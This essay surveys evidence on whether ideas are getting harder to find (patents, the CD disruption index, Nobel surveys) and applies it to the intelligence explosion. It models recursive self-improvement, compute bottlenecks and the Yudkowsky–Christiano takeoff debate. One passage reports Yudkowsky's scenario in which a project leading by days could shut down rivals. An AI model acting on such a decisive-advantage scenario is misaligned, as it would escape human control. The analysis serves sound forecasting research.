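Their point about talent is harder to dismiss. Dividing by wages corrects for a loss of talent only if the best people earn much more than the rest, but researchers' pay varies far less than their achievements. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, about 22% more than the average male graduate. If the chip industry had lost a hundred people like him, Bloom's figures would barely have changed.

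Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues tested this by raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, which means 18 times as many researchers do the work of about 9 times as many. In their reply to Guzey's group, they ask whether anyone really believes that the effective number of people working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. Nobody in this dispute believes that, so the decline in research productivity for chips looks real, but it could be well below 18-fold.

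For the whole economy, the main objection is to using total factor productivity (TFP) as a measure of technological progress. According to Guzey and colleagues, American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Meanwhile, transistors per chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its technology clearly did not get worse over that half century. TFP also misses most of the value of free services. Wikipedia may even lower TFP, because it replaced encyclopedias that people paid for.

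So TFP is a bad guide to innovation in any one decade or country, but it's much less plausible that bad measurement explains the whole American trend. If research productivity had stayed constant, a 23-fold rise in effort should have made growth 23 times faster. TFP growth of 2% a year in the 1930s, for example, would have risen to 46% a year now. The internet has benefits that TFP misses, but they aren't large enough to account for that much growth.

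### More patents, but not more growth

The link between research and growth can be weak even if ideas aren't scarce. Asterisk magazine gives the example of seed companies that keep inventing better seeds while farmers don't buy them, perhaps because trying a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom's method would count that as a fall in the seed researchers' productivity.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked US patents to the Census Bureau's records of private firms with employees. They tried to measure separately how much research it took to get a patent and how much growth followed from one. Firms' research spending, adjusted for inflation, roughly tripled between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level.

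Earlier economists found that patents per dollar had fallen, and Fort and colleagues found the same decline among publicly traded companies. But these companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, so a study of them alone misses much of the innovation.

Patents vary widely in value, and a firm can file more of them without inventing more. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations by other firms, which rose per dollar of research and then levelled off. They also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply, fell back and ended somewhat above where they started. The surge coincided with the spread of personal computers and the internet, so the pattern looks more like a burst than a steady trend.

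They also looked at what happens when the same firm spends more on research. Doubling its spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. This doesn't prove that the extra research caused the extra patents, since a firm with a promising new technology may increase both. In one test that points the other way, the average number of ordinary patents per firm declined after allowing for research spending, but most of the other 17 versions of the test showed no such trend.

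The second step, from patents to growth, is where Fort and colleagues find the trouble. They divided the sales growth of patenting firms into the part predicted by new patents, the part predicted by hiring and everything else:

| Period | Total growth | From patents | From hiring | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5% | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12% | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27% | 2 | 6 | 19 |
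| 1992–1997 | 11% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10% | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2 | 5 | −1 |

(The last three columns are percentage points and may not add up exactly. The large figure for 1987–1992 is partly due to a change in the data, because the census of financial firms begins in 1992.)

New patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every period, with no sign of a decline. "Everything else" contributed 8 points as late as 2002–2007 and turned negative after that. So the number of patents doesn't explain why growth weakened.

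Nobody knows what those reasons are. Asterisk blames markets, citing research that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest firms are better at keeping rivals out. But if new ideas have become less useful to other firms, that may partly be because the ideas are worse, which a patent count wouldn't show.

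Fort's results also contradict Bloom's less than the title suggests, because Bloom's team measures percentage growth and Fort's counts patents. Suppose 100 researchers add 50 ideas a year to a stock of 1,000, and later 300 researchers add 225 a year to a stock of 4,500. Each researcher now produces 0.75 ideas a year instead of 0.5. But the stock still grows by 5% a year, with three times as many researchers, so research productivity in Bloom's sense has fallen by two-thirds. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents needn't mean faster growth in the stock of patents. They report that the stock's growth rate did rise over the period, but it would have had to triple to keep up with research spending.

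### Research that rivals soon make obsolete

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a different diagnosis from Census data on American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. They note that if research productivity were really falling by 8–10% a year, as Bloom's figures for individual firms imply, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets. The budgets grew. (This isn't decisive, since strong demand can justify less productive research, as it did for chips.)

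They estimated how much a firm's sales rise when it adds to its accumulated research, after accounting for its workers, machines and materials. The return on an extra dollar of that research roughly doubled after the 1970s, so research seems to have become more effective for individual firms.

To explain why this didn't produce faster growth, Ando and colleagues treat research like a machine that loses value over time. A firm will invest until the yearly return just covers the cost of holding the asset:

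return = price of research × (interest rate + rate of obsolescence)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the price is 1, the interest rate is 5% and research loses 15% of its value each year. The return then has to be 20% to cover both. If the return doubles to 40% while the interest rate drops to 2%, the rate of obsolescence must have risen to 38%. Research would then lose half its value in about a year and a half, instead of a little over four years. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research have both fallen since the 1970s, so Ando and colleagues conclude that obsolescence must have risen a lot.

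Their explanation is that rivals' research has improved too. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 competitors. Lotus released a better program in 1983 and quickly took over the market. The research behind VisiCalc had succeeded, but it stopped being worth anything to the firm. When this happens more often, every company can earn a high return on its research for a short time while the industry advances no faster.

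Ando and colleagues infer much of this by ruling out other explanations, which is risky. Their second piece of evidence is that firms cut their own research when rivals spend more, and that this response has become stronger since 1990. But Fort and colleagues find that manufacturers' share of American patents has dropped from over 70% to about 30%, so Ando and colleagues' result may not hold for software or services.

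### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

Patents and sales leave out most of basic science. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists at leading universities which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. A physicist might have to choose between the neutron and the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Collison and Nielsen then scored each decade by how often scientists chose its discoveries.

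In physics, 93 people judged 1,370 pairs of discoveries. Those from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists were developing quantum mechanics, did best. Later decades did worse, apart from a partial recovery in the 1960s. In chemistry and in medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century did slightly better than earlier ones. Since the number of scientists and the money spent on them had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing much less for the effort put into it.

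A great strength of the survey is that the judges knew what the discoveries were, but their scores are only rankings. The judges might have given the same answers whether each decade's best work was twice as important as the last decade's or only 10% more important. Nobel committees also award one prize per field each year, so a field that made five great discoveries a year would get no more prizes than if it made one. This only partly weakens the survey's evidence, because committees with more candidates should pick better winners, and in physics the winners didn't get better.

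Recent work is especially hard to judge because, unlike older discoveries, it hasn't had decades to prove useful and get into textbooks. Collison and Nielsen left out everything after the 1980s, because committees had so far given few prizes for later work. They took the shortage of recent prizes as a bad sign, at least for physics. It may be, but committees often wait a long time to be sure. Peter Higgs published his theory in 1964 and got his prize in 2013. The makers of AlphaFold2 waited only four years, so committees can act quickly when an advance is easy to verify.

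### The CD index

Citation data cover millions of papers, including recent ones, and don't depend on anyone's opinion. The best-known measure of this kind is the CD index, the disruption index on which researchers had already disagreed over missing references. The letters stand for "consolidating", when later authors cite a study together with its sources, and "disruptive", when they cite it alone. The formula is

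CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the study but none of its sources, j is the number that cite the study and at least one of its sources, and k is the number that cite only the sources. Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the study, 20 cite it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. Then

CD = (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4

The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites the study also cites its sources, to 1, when none of them do. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.62 five years after publication.

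In a 2023 *Nature* article, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell similarly after 1980. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly the same. The average fell because scientists were publishing far more papers that were less disruptive. That fits the claim that research yields less per researcher, but it doesn't suggest that breakthroughs have stopped.

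But the early averages look suspicious. It's hard to believe that the average social-science paper of 1945 was nearly as disruptive as the discovery of the double helix.

### Papers with no recorded references

Some entries in citation databases have no recorded references, often because nobody entered them. Such an entry has no sources for later authors to cite, so j and k are both zero and the formula becomes i/i. Any such entry that is cited scores 1, the highest possible score, whatever it contains. Holst and his co-authors argued in *Nature* on 12 August 2026 that these entries distort the trend.

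The effect could be large. Suppose that 40% of the entries from an early year lack references and so score 1, compared with 5% from a recent year, and that all other papers average 0.1 in both years. The overall average then falls by about two-thirds, from 0.46 to about 0.15, even though the other papers are as disruptive as before.

The reply in the same exchange was that a sizeable decline remains without these entries. If so, missing references can't fully explain the decline. But the original averages aren't a good guide to its size, because removing these perfect scores lowers the average most in the years that had the most of them.

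Excluding these entries doesn't solve another problem, which is that papers now cite more sources than they used to. A study's sources are therefore more likely to be cited by later papers that don't cite the study itself. In the worked example, if 120 later papers cited only the sources, rather than 20, the score would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the same papers cite the study in the same way. Any long-run comparison has to correct for this, and the answer will depend partly on the method of correction.

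Park, Leahey and Funk also helped write an inventory of 105 studies on the subject. They know the literature well, but they have a stake in the result, so the inventory isn't an independent check on their work. The number of studies matters less than how much their methods and data differ, because 105 studies that used the same index and databases could all contain the same error.

Julien Larrègue and Yves Gingras, who study the sociology of science, raise the more basic objection that the index doesn't measure innovation. This seems right, at least for individual papers. In 1965 Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham published a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in atoms and solids. Physicists and chemists now use it constantly, and it helped win Kohn a Nobel prize. The paper's score is −0.22 because the people who cited it also cited the earlier theory it was built on.

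## The intelligence-explosion argument and what past progress implies for it

If each advance takes more research than the last, the pace of progress depends on how fast research input can grow. The argument for an intelligence explosion concerns what happens when research produces more researchers. The outcome depends largely on how quickly research gets harder, and past progress offers some evidence about that.

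### The premise Good left out

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph. The full argument needs four premises:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design machines better than itself.
3. Better researchers speed up research by more than rising difficulty slows it down. (This is the premise that the history of research bears on.)
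4. Nothing else that research needs, such as hardware or time for experiments, holds it back for long.

If all four are true, machines will improve at an increasing rate and leave human intelligence far behind. Good stated only the first two and wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion might not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

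The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state what was missing. His "proportionality thesis", quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), is that an increase in the intelligence of some systems yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. But even this wouldn't guarantee acceleration. If each generation is 10% better than the last but takes 20% longer to design, improvement continues forever but keeps slowing down.

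But the first premise is stronger than it needs to be. Yudkowsky points out that a machine could start the process by being good at computer science, even if it were bad at charming people. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight, so the designer doesn't have to surpass us at everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates why thresholds matter with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off each time. Then each neutron began to produce on average 1.0006 new ones, and the number doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction. The doubling was this slow because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that appear after a delay. If the reactor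 had reached 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes, as well as on whether it passes the threshold. He claims only that we need to know the equivalent numbers for AI, not that AI must behave like uranium.

### When a loop speeds up

A simple equation shows when AI software would speed up its own improvement. Let A be the quality of the software, measured so that software twice as good can do twice as much research on the same computers. Let S be research input. Then

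growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate, and if it's lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the software improves.

Suppose first that S is a fixed number of humans. Then only A changes, so its growth rate falls as long as β is above zero, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the last. If the number of humans grows by a constant percentage each year, A eventually grows at r times that percentage, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio.

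Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware. When A doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, so S is proportional to A. Replacing S with A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4 months, all the later ones together can't take the total beyond

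4 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 31 months

At that point the model gives infinitely good software. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last:

| Doubling | Fixed number of humans, β = 0.4 | AI researchers, β = 0.4 | AI researchers, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Fifth | 12.1 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Tenth | 48.5 | 1.1 | 13.9 |
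| All ten | 188 | 23 | 81 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the last column this takes less than seven years even though r is below 1 and progress is slowing down, so a loop that fails to explode could still matter a great deal. (The comparison flatters AI somewhat, because the number of human researchers has in fact been growing.)

The value of r also doesn't determine the speed. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is again 1.5, but the model's limit moves from 31 months to 60.

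In the model, better software only adds researchers. Yudkowsky thinks that faster and especially better-designed minds would matter much more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees can do the work of a human scientist. If S grew as A^1.5, for example, software progress would need an r of only 0.67 to accelerate. A shortage of hardware for experiments would raise the required r.

### How large is r?

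When input and output both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the output divided by that of the input. The figures that Bloom and colleagues collected give very different values for different fields:

| Field | Measure of output | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | about 5 |
| Corn | Yield | about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | about 0.3 |

(The values for corn are rough, because they use the average growth in yields of four crops. They also depend on which research one counts.)

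It would be a mistake to predict AI's value from these three, because the feedback loop requires an output that does research. Doubling the yield of a cornfield doesn't double the number of corn scientists, and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much chip design. So neither the high value for chips nor the low value for the economy shows whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion.

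Software is more relevant. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency triples. The number of staff at leading AI companies and computing capacity have roughly tripled each year too, so r is about 1.

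That figure is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put r between 0.4 and 2.1. If research input had only doubled each year, the range would be 0.6 to 3.3. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a similar range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The threshold of 1 is well inside all these ranges, so we can't tell from the data whether the loop would accelerate.

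AI companies also made these gains while the computing power used for training grew four- to fivefold a year, and some of the improvements work best on large systems. If hardware were fixed, r could be lower.

### Chollet's argument that progress would stall

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that a self-improving AI would soon stop getting much better. He observed that the number of scientists had grown exponentially for centuries and their computing power for decades, while science seemed to advance at a constant pace. Nobody would say that people understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. He concluded that discoveries become exponentially harder, which cancels out the growth in resources. An AI with fixed resources would face the same rising difficulty, so its progress would fade.

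It isn't obvious how to check whether progress in physics was linear, since nobody has a unit for it. The survey of Nobel-winning discoveries, which Chollet later cited in support, gives only rankings. Whether progress is linear also depends on what one counts. Chip makers produced one doubling every two years, which is linear if one counts doublings, and r for chips was about 5.

The stall doesn't follow even if he is right about the past. Suppose each advance is twice as hard as the one before, and the number of human researchers doubles every 20 years. Humans then make an advance every 20 years, which is the linear progress he describes. If an AI took over the research and each advance tripled its research capacity, each would take two-thirds as long as the last, and progress would explode. If each advance added only 50%, each would take a third longer than the last, and progress would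 slow down. Both outcomes are consistent with the same history, because human scientists' discoveries never increased their own brainpower.

Chollet also simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time with 100 units of effort each and chose the discoveries that would give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

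Total impact in his figures grows roughly as the square root of effort. Two researchers achieved 1.39 times as much as one, and three achieved 1.69 times as much, while the square roots of 2 and 3 are 1.41 and 1.73. He calls the drop in impact from each researcher to the next an exponential decline, but an exponential decline would have cut the third researcher's impact by the same proportion as the second's, to 120. The square-root pattern should hold until about two-thirds of the possible impact is gone.

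Under a square-root relationship, doubling the effort gives half a doubling of output, so r is 0.5. In the equation, λ is 1 and β is 2. If effort grew exponentially, such a field would also advance exponentially for as long as the pattern held. A self-improving AI with the same r would advance linearly and would stall only when the discoveries began to run out.

Chollet assumes that big discoveries run out, because he thinks there is only so much to learn about intelligence. That must be true eventually, but it matters whether the limit is just above human ability or a million times beyond it. He admits that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained, and that he chose random numbers because he had no data. He also assumes, reasonably, that new paradigms that open up new fields become harder to find, so they add discoveries only at a linear rate.

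He also wrote that since 1960 computers had become a million times faster, while algorithms had become only a few times better. AI has not followed that pattern since. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

### Old trends and new kinds of researchers

Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing power projected the same trend even after a $1,000 computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. Engineers improve chips, so the trend should depend on how many engineers there are and how fast they think. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if it still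 needed 18 months to double the speed of a computer.

The simplest calculation along these lines, which Yudkowsky calls "fully naive", assumes that the researchers run on the computers they are improving. Computer speed then doubles in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and becomes infinite after 36 months. This ignores that each doubling has required more chip researchers than the last. If we include that, with an r of 5 for chips and a λ of 1, each doubling still takes only 0.57 times as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after 42 months. Building a chip factory takes years, which would delay the explosion more than rising difficulty does. This is one reason Yudkowsky expects an AI to improve its software first.

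Hanson objects that quantities such as "research difficulty" are easy to invent and hard to check. He prefers to extrapolate measured trends, such as his own sequence of growth periods for hunting, farming and industry. Yudkowsky answers that everyone who argues this way picks a different trend. Kurzweil chose computing power, Hanson chose economic transitions, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true so far.

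Yudkowsky seems right that a trend produced by human researchers is a poor guide to what much faster researchers would do. But Hanson's objection still has some force, because the alternative requires values for λ and β that nobody has measured well.

Yudkowsky bases some of his confidence on human evolution. Our ancestors did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He infers that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence, and that the human brain is unlikely to be near any natural limit. He concedes that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger, which would hide some of the rising difficulty. We also lack a good scale for comparing the two gains. I think the argument is decent evidence against a ceiling at the human level, but we can't infer much from it about r for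 software engineering.

### One decisive system or many small advances

Yudkowsky, Hanson and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano all expect AI to speed up progress enormously. They disagree mostly about what happens before the most powerful systems exist.

Yudkowsky expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a self-improving system either gets stuck without human help or starts to improve explosively, and few systems stay in between for long. He names three possible triggers: an insight that lets an AI redesign more of its own thinking, a population of self-modifying programs that starts to improve without levelling off, or somebody deciding to use an unprecedented amount of computing power. One project could then pull far ahead, and a lead of seven days might be enough for it to shut down its rivals.

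In the equation, growth switches from slowing down to speeding up when λ passes β, but the change can be gradual. If λ exceeds β by just 0.02, the doubling time takes 50 doublings to halve, which is too slow to call an explosion. For growth to take off suddenly, λ must rise well above β, perhaps because AI goes from assisting researchers to replacing them.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already valuable and already speeds up research. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. The name is misleading, because AI has large effects earlier in this scenario than in Yudkowsky's.

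Hanson expects progress to come from many small contributions across the whole economy. As Yudkowsky describes this view, no single AI adds more than a tiny fraction of total progress, because developers trade improvements and those who fall behind can easily catch up. Hanson's best-known scenario involves software copies of human brains and a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky complained that this counted extra workers but not smarter ones. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible.

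MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published a September 2021 debate between him and Christiano. One of their examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Yudkowsky saw it as a sudden leap. Christiano thought he was exaggerating the leap, and said rapid progress had been possible because so few people had previously invested in getting computers to play Go. That fits the survey of technologies, in which sudden jumps were far more common in neglected features than in a product's main purpose. If Christiano is right, AI research should improve fairly smoothly, since companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

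Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to identify near-term events they disagreed about. One they did find was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached it. This favours Yudkowsky only modestly, because he had considered the result about twice as likely as Christiano had.

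A specialised program largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, with no intelligence explosion beforehand. This counts against Yudkowsky, whose 2013 scenario had an AI solving the problem after it had already improved itself far beyond human level. Impressive abilities have arrived one at a time so far, as Christiano and Hanson would expect. Yudkowsky had himself become more open to Hanson's view by 2013, because chess programs improved faster once their programmers shared the code.

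### A smooth curve can still be fast

People often assume that smooth progress would leave plenty of time to react. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano gives an example in which it doesn't. Suppose AI can replace human workers in every job, and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the world economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
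|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows by the same percentage every year, but in only four years the economy goes from an ordinary-looking growth rate of 2% a year to doubling in a single year. By Christiano's definition, this case is almost exactly on the border between a slow takeoff and a fast one, because the economy grows 1.98-fold over the first four years and a little growth in human output would make that a full doubling.

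Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance and later raised this to 40–50%, but most of the increase came from scenarios close to the border between slow and fast. He still gave less than a 10% chance to the kind of abrupt leap that Yudkowsky's allies describe. The two camps therefore differ less in practice than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest.

The survey of past jumps can't settle the argument. Christiano could accept that a third of the technologies surveyed made a very large jump and still expect AI not to make one. Yudkowsky could accept a much lower share and still expect a jump from AI, because AI could design its successors and ships and bridges can't.

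There are even fewer cases in world output. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one likely case, around the start of farming in about 9000 BC, for which records are sparse. The doubling within 300 years after 1300 doesn't strictly count. Output hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200 years, but it had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period.

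### Is the loop already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is the most detailed attempt to measure the loop. Cunningham and his fellow economists mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it so differently. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training hardware. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities would become infinite within a finite time.

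Their main tool is elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They trace every path by which better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements, multiply the elasticities along each path and add up the paths. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. In the simplest version there are two paths. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, with a strength of 1 − β in the notation used above. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI systems, which do better research, with a strength of λ if research input is proportional to A. The condition is then

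(1 − β) + λ > 1

which is the same as saying that λ is larger than β, or that r is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues add a third kind of path, through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, and companies spend it on more computers and data, which make AI more capable. This path could raise the total above 1 even if the software loop alone did not, although it would work more slowly.

They also show how an acceleration could be short-lived. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing, and AI helps improve only one. Even if that step came to need no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient. They think such brief spurts are likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of research than at others. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy.

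They assess the current situation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Historically, each one-point gain has required about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With r at about 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Early studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work, but in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have required a more than tenfold rise in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that even the fourfold figure is too high. In a separate survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times,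 which would be only 2–4% per point.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate the economists cite, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so the 9% figure would be enough. If algorithms improve by only 50% a year, the threshold is 42%, far above the 9% figure. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what one would need to measure than for judging whether the acceleration has begun.

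The benefit per point is probably rising too. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. However, when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while human researchers' returns fell much more slowly.

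In a note published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They most need to know how much a more capable model adds to research effort. AI companies could estimate this by giving better models to randomly chosen teams. They could also publish how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI agents, since there are almost no public figures on this spending.

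## More computing capacity or better research

Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion concerns hardware. A company can make as many copies of an AI system that does good research as its computers can run, but building more computers takes years. If better research can make up for scarce hardware, AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement on existing computers. Otherwise, each increase in AI labour will add less than the last. The returns ratio r can't settle this, because the simple equation behind it treats all research input as a single quantity.

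### What computing capacity buys

A company can use computing capacity to run more AI researchers, run them faster, or do more and larger experiments. These uses compete, since a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends.

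Research output grows more slowly than the number of researchers, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would test about 63 different ideas and two hundred would test about 87, so doubling the workforce gets only 37% more ideas tested. A manager could prevent duplication by assigning the ideas, but coordination takes time too, and often nobody can tell which idea to try next until the last result is known. When each step depends on the last in this way, faster researchers help more than extra ones, as long as they don't have to wait for slow experiments.

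Research quality is how much a researcher learns from a given amount of hardware. A researcher can learn more by choosing a more important problem, designing a more informative experiment or thinking of a concept that makes sense of old results. The skill of choosing problems and experiments is often called research taste. A researcher who can tell from a small test whether an idea will work in a large model needs much less hardware than one who has to try it at full size.

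### Unlimited labour on fixed hardware

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose that AI labour and the hardware for experiments have equal weight and that both start at 1. The standard formula is then

research output = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × hardware^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With hardware still at 1, only the hardware term is left, and output can never exceed

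2^(σ/(1 − σ))

At a σ of 0.5, unlimited AI labour therefore only doubles research output. At 0.9 it can raise output up to 512-fold, and at 1 or above there is no limit:

| Increase in AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| Million-fold | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | no limit | no limit |

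In the short run, how close σ is to 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1. Up to a hundredfold increase in labour, a σ of 0.9 gives nearly the same results as a σ of 1. Reaching half of the 512-fold limit at that σ would take more than seven billion times as much labour. The equal weights are also arbitrary. If hardware had a weight of one-fifth, the limit at a σ of 0.5 would be fivefold instead of twofold.

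Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind in its own engineering. Its AI model Claude now writes most of the company's code, so human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. When one step speeds up, the next slowest step limits the whole process.

The same formula helps interpret companies' productivity figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In July, METR (2026) applied the formula to coding and all other work to estimate how much such a rise increases total output. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code means 2.7 to 2.9 times as much total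 output, whether σ is 0.5 or 2. If they spent only a quarter of their time coding, it means 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. Even these figures assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

The best-known attempt to measure σ for AI research produced two very different values. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that if computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace people with computers will buy much more computing per employee. They estimated σ as the percentage change in computing per employee for each 1% change in relative prices.

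With hardware measured by the amount of computing, σ was 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had bought far more of it per person. By this estimate, a shortage of hardware would not stop an intelligence explosion.

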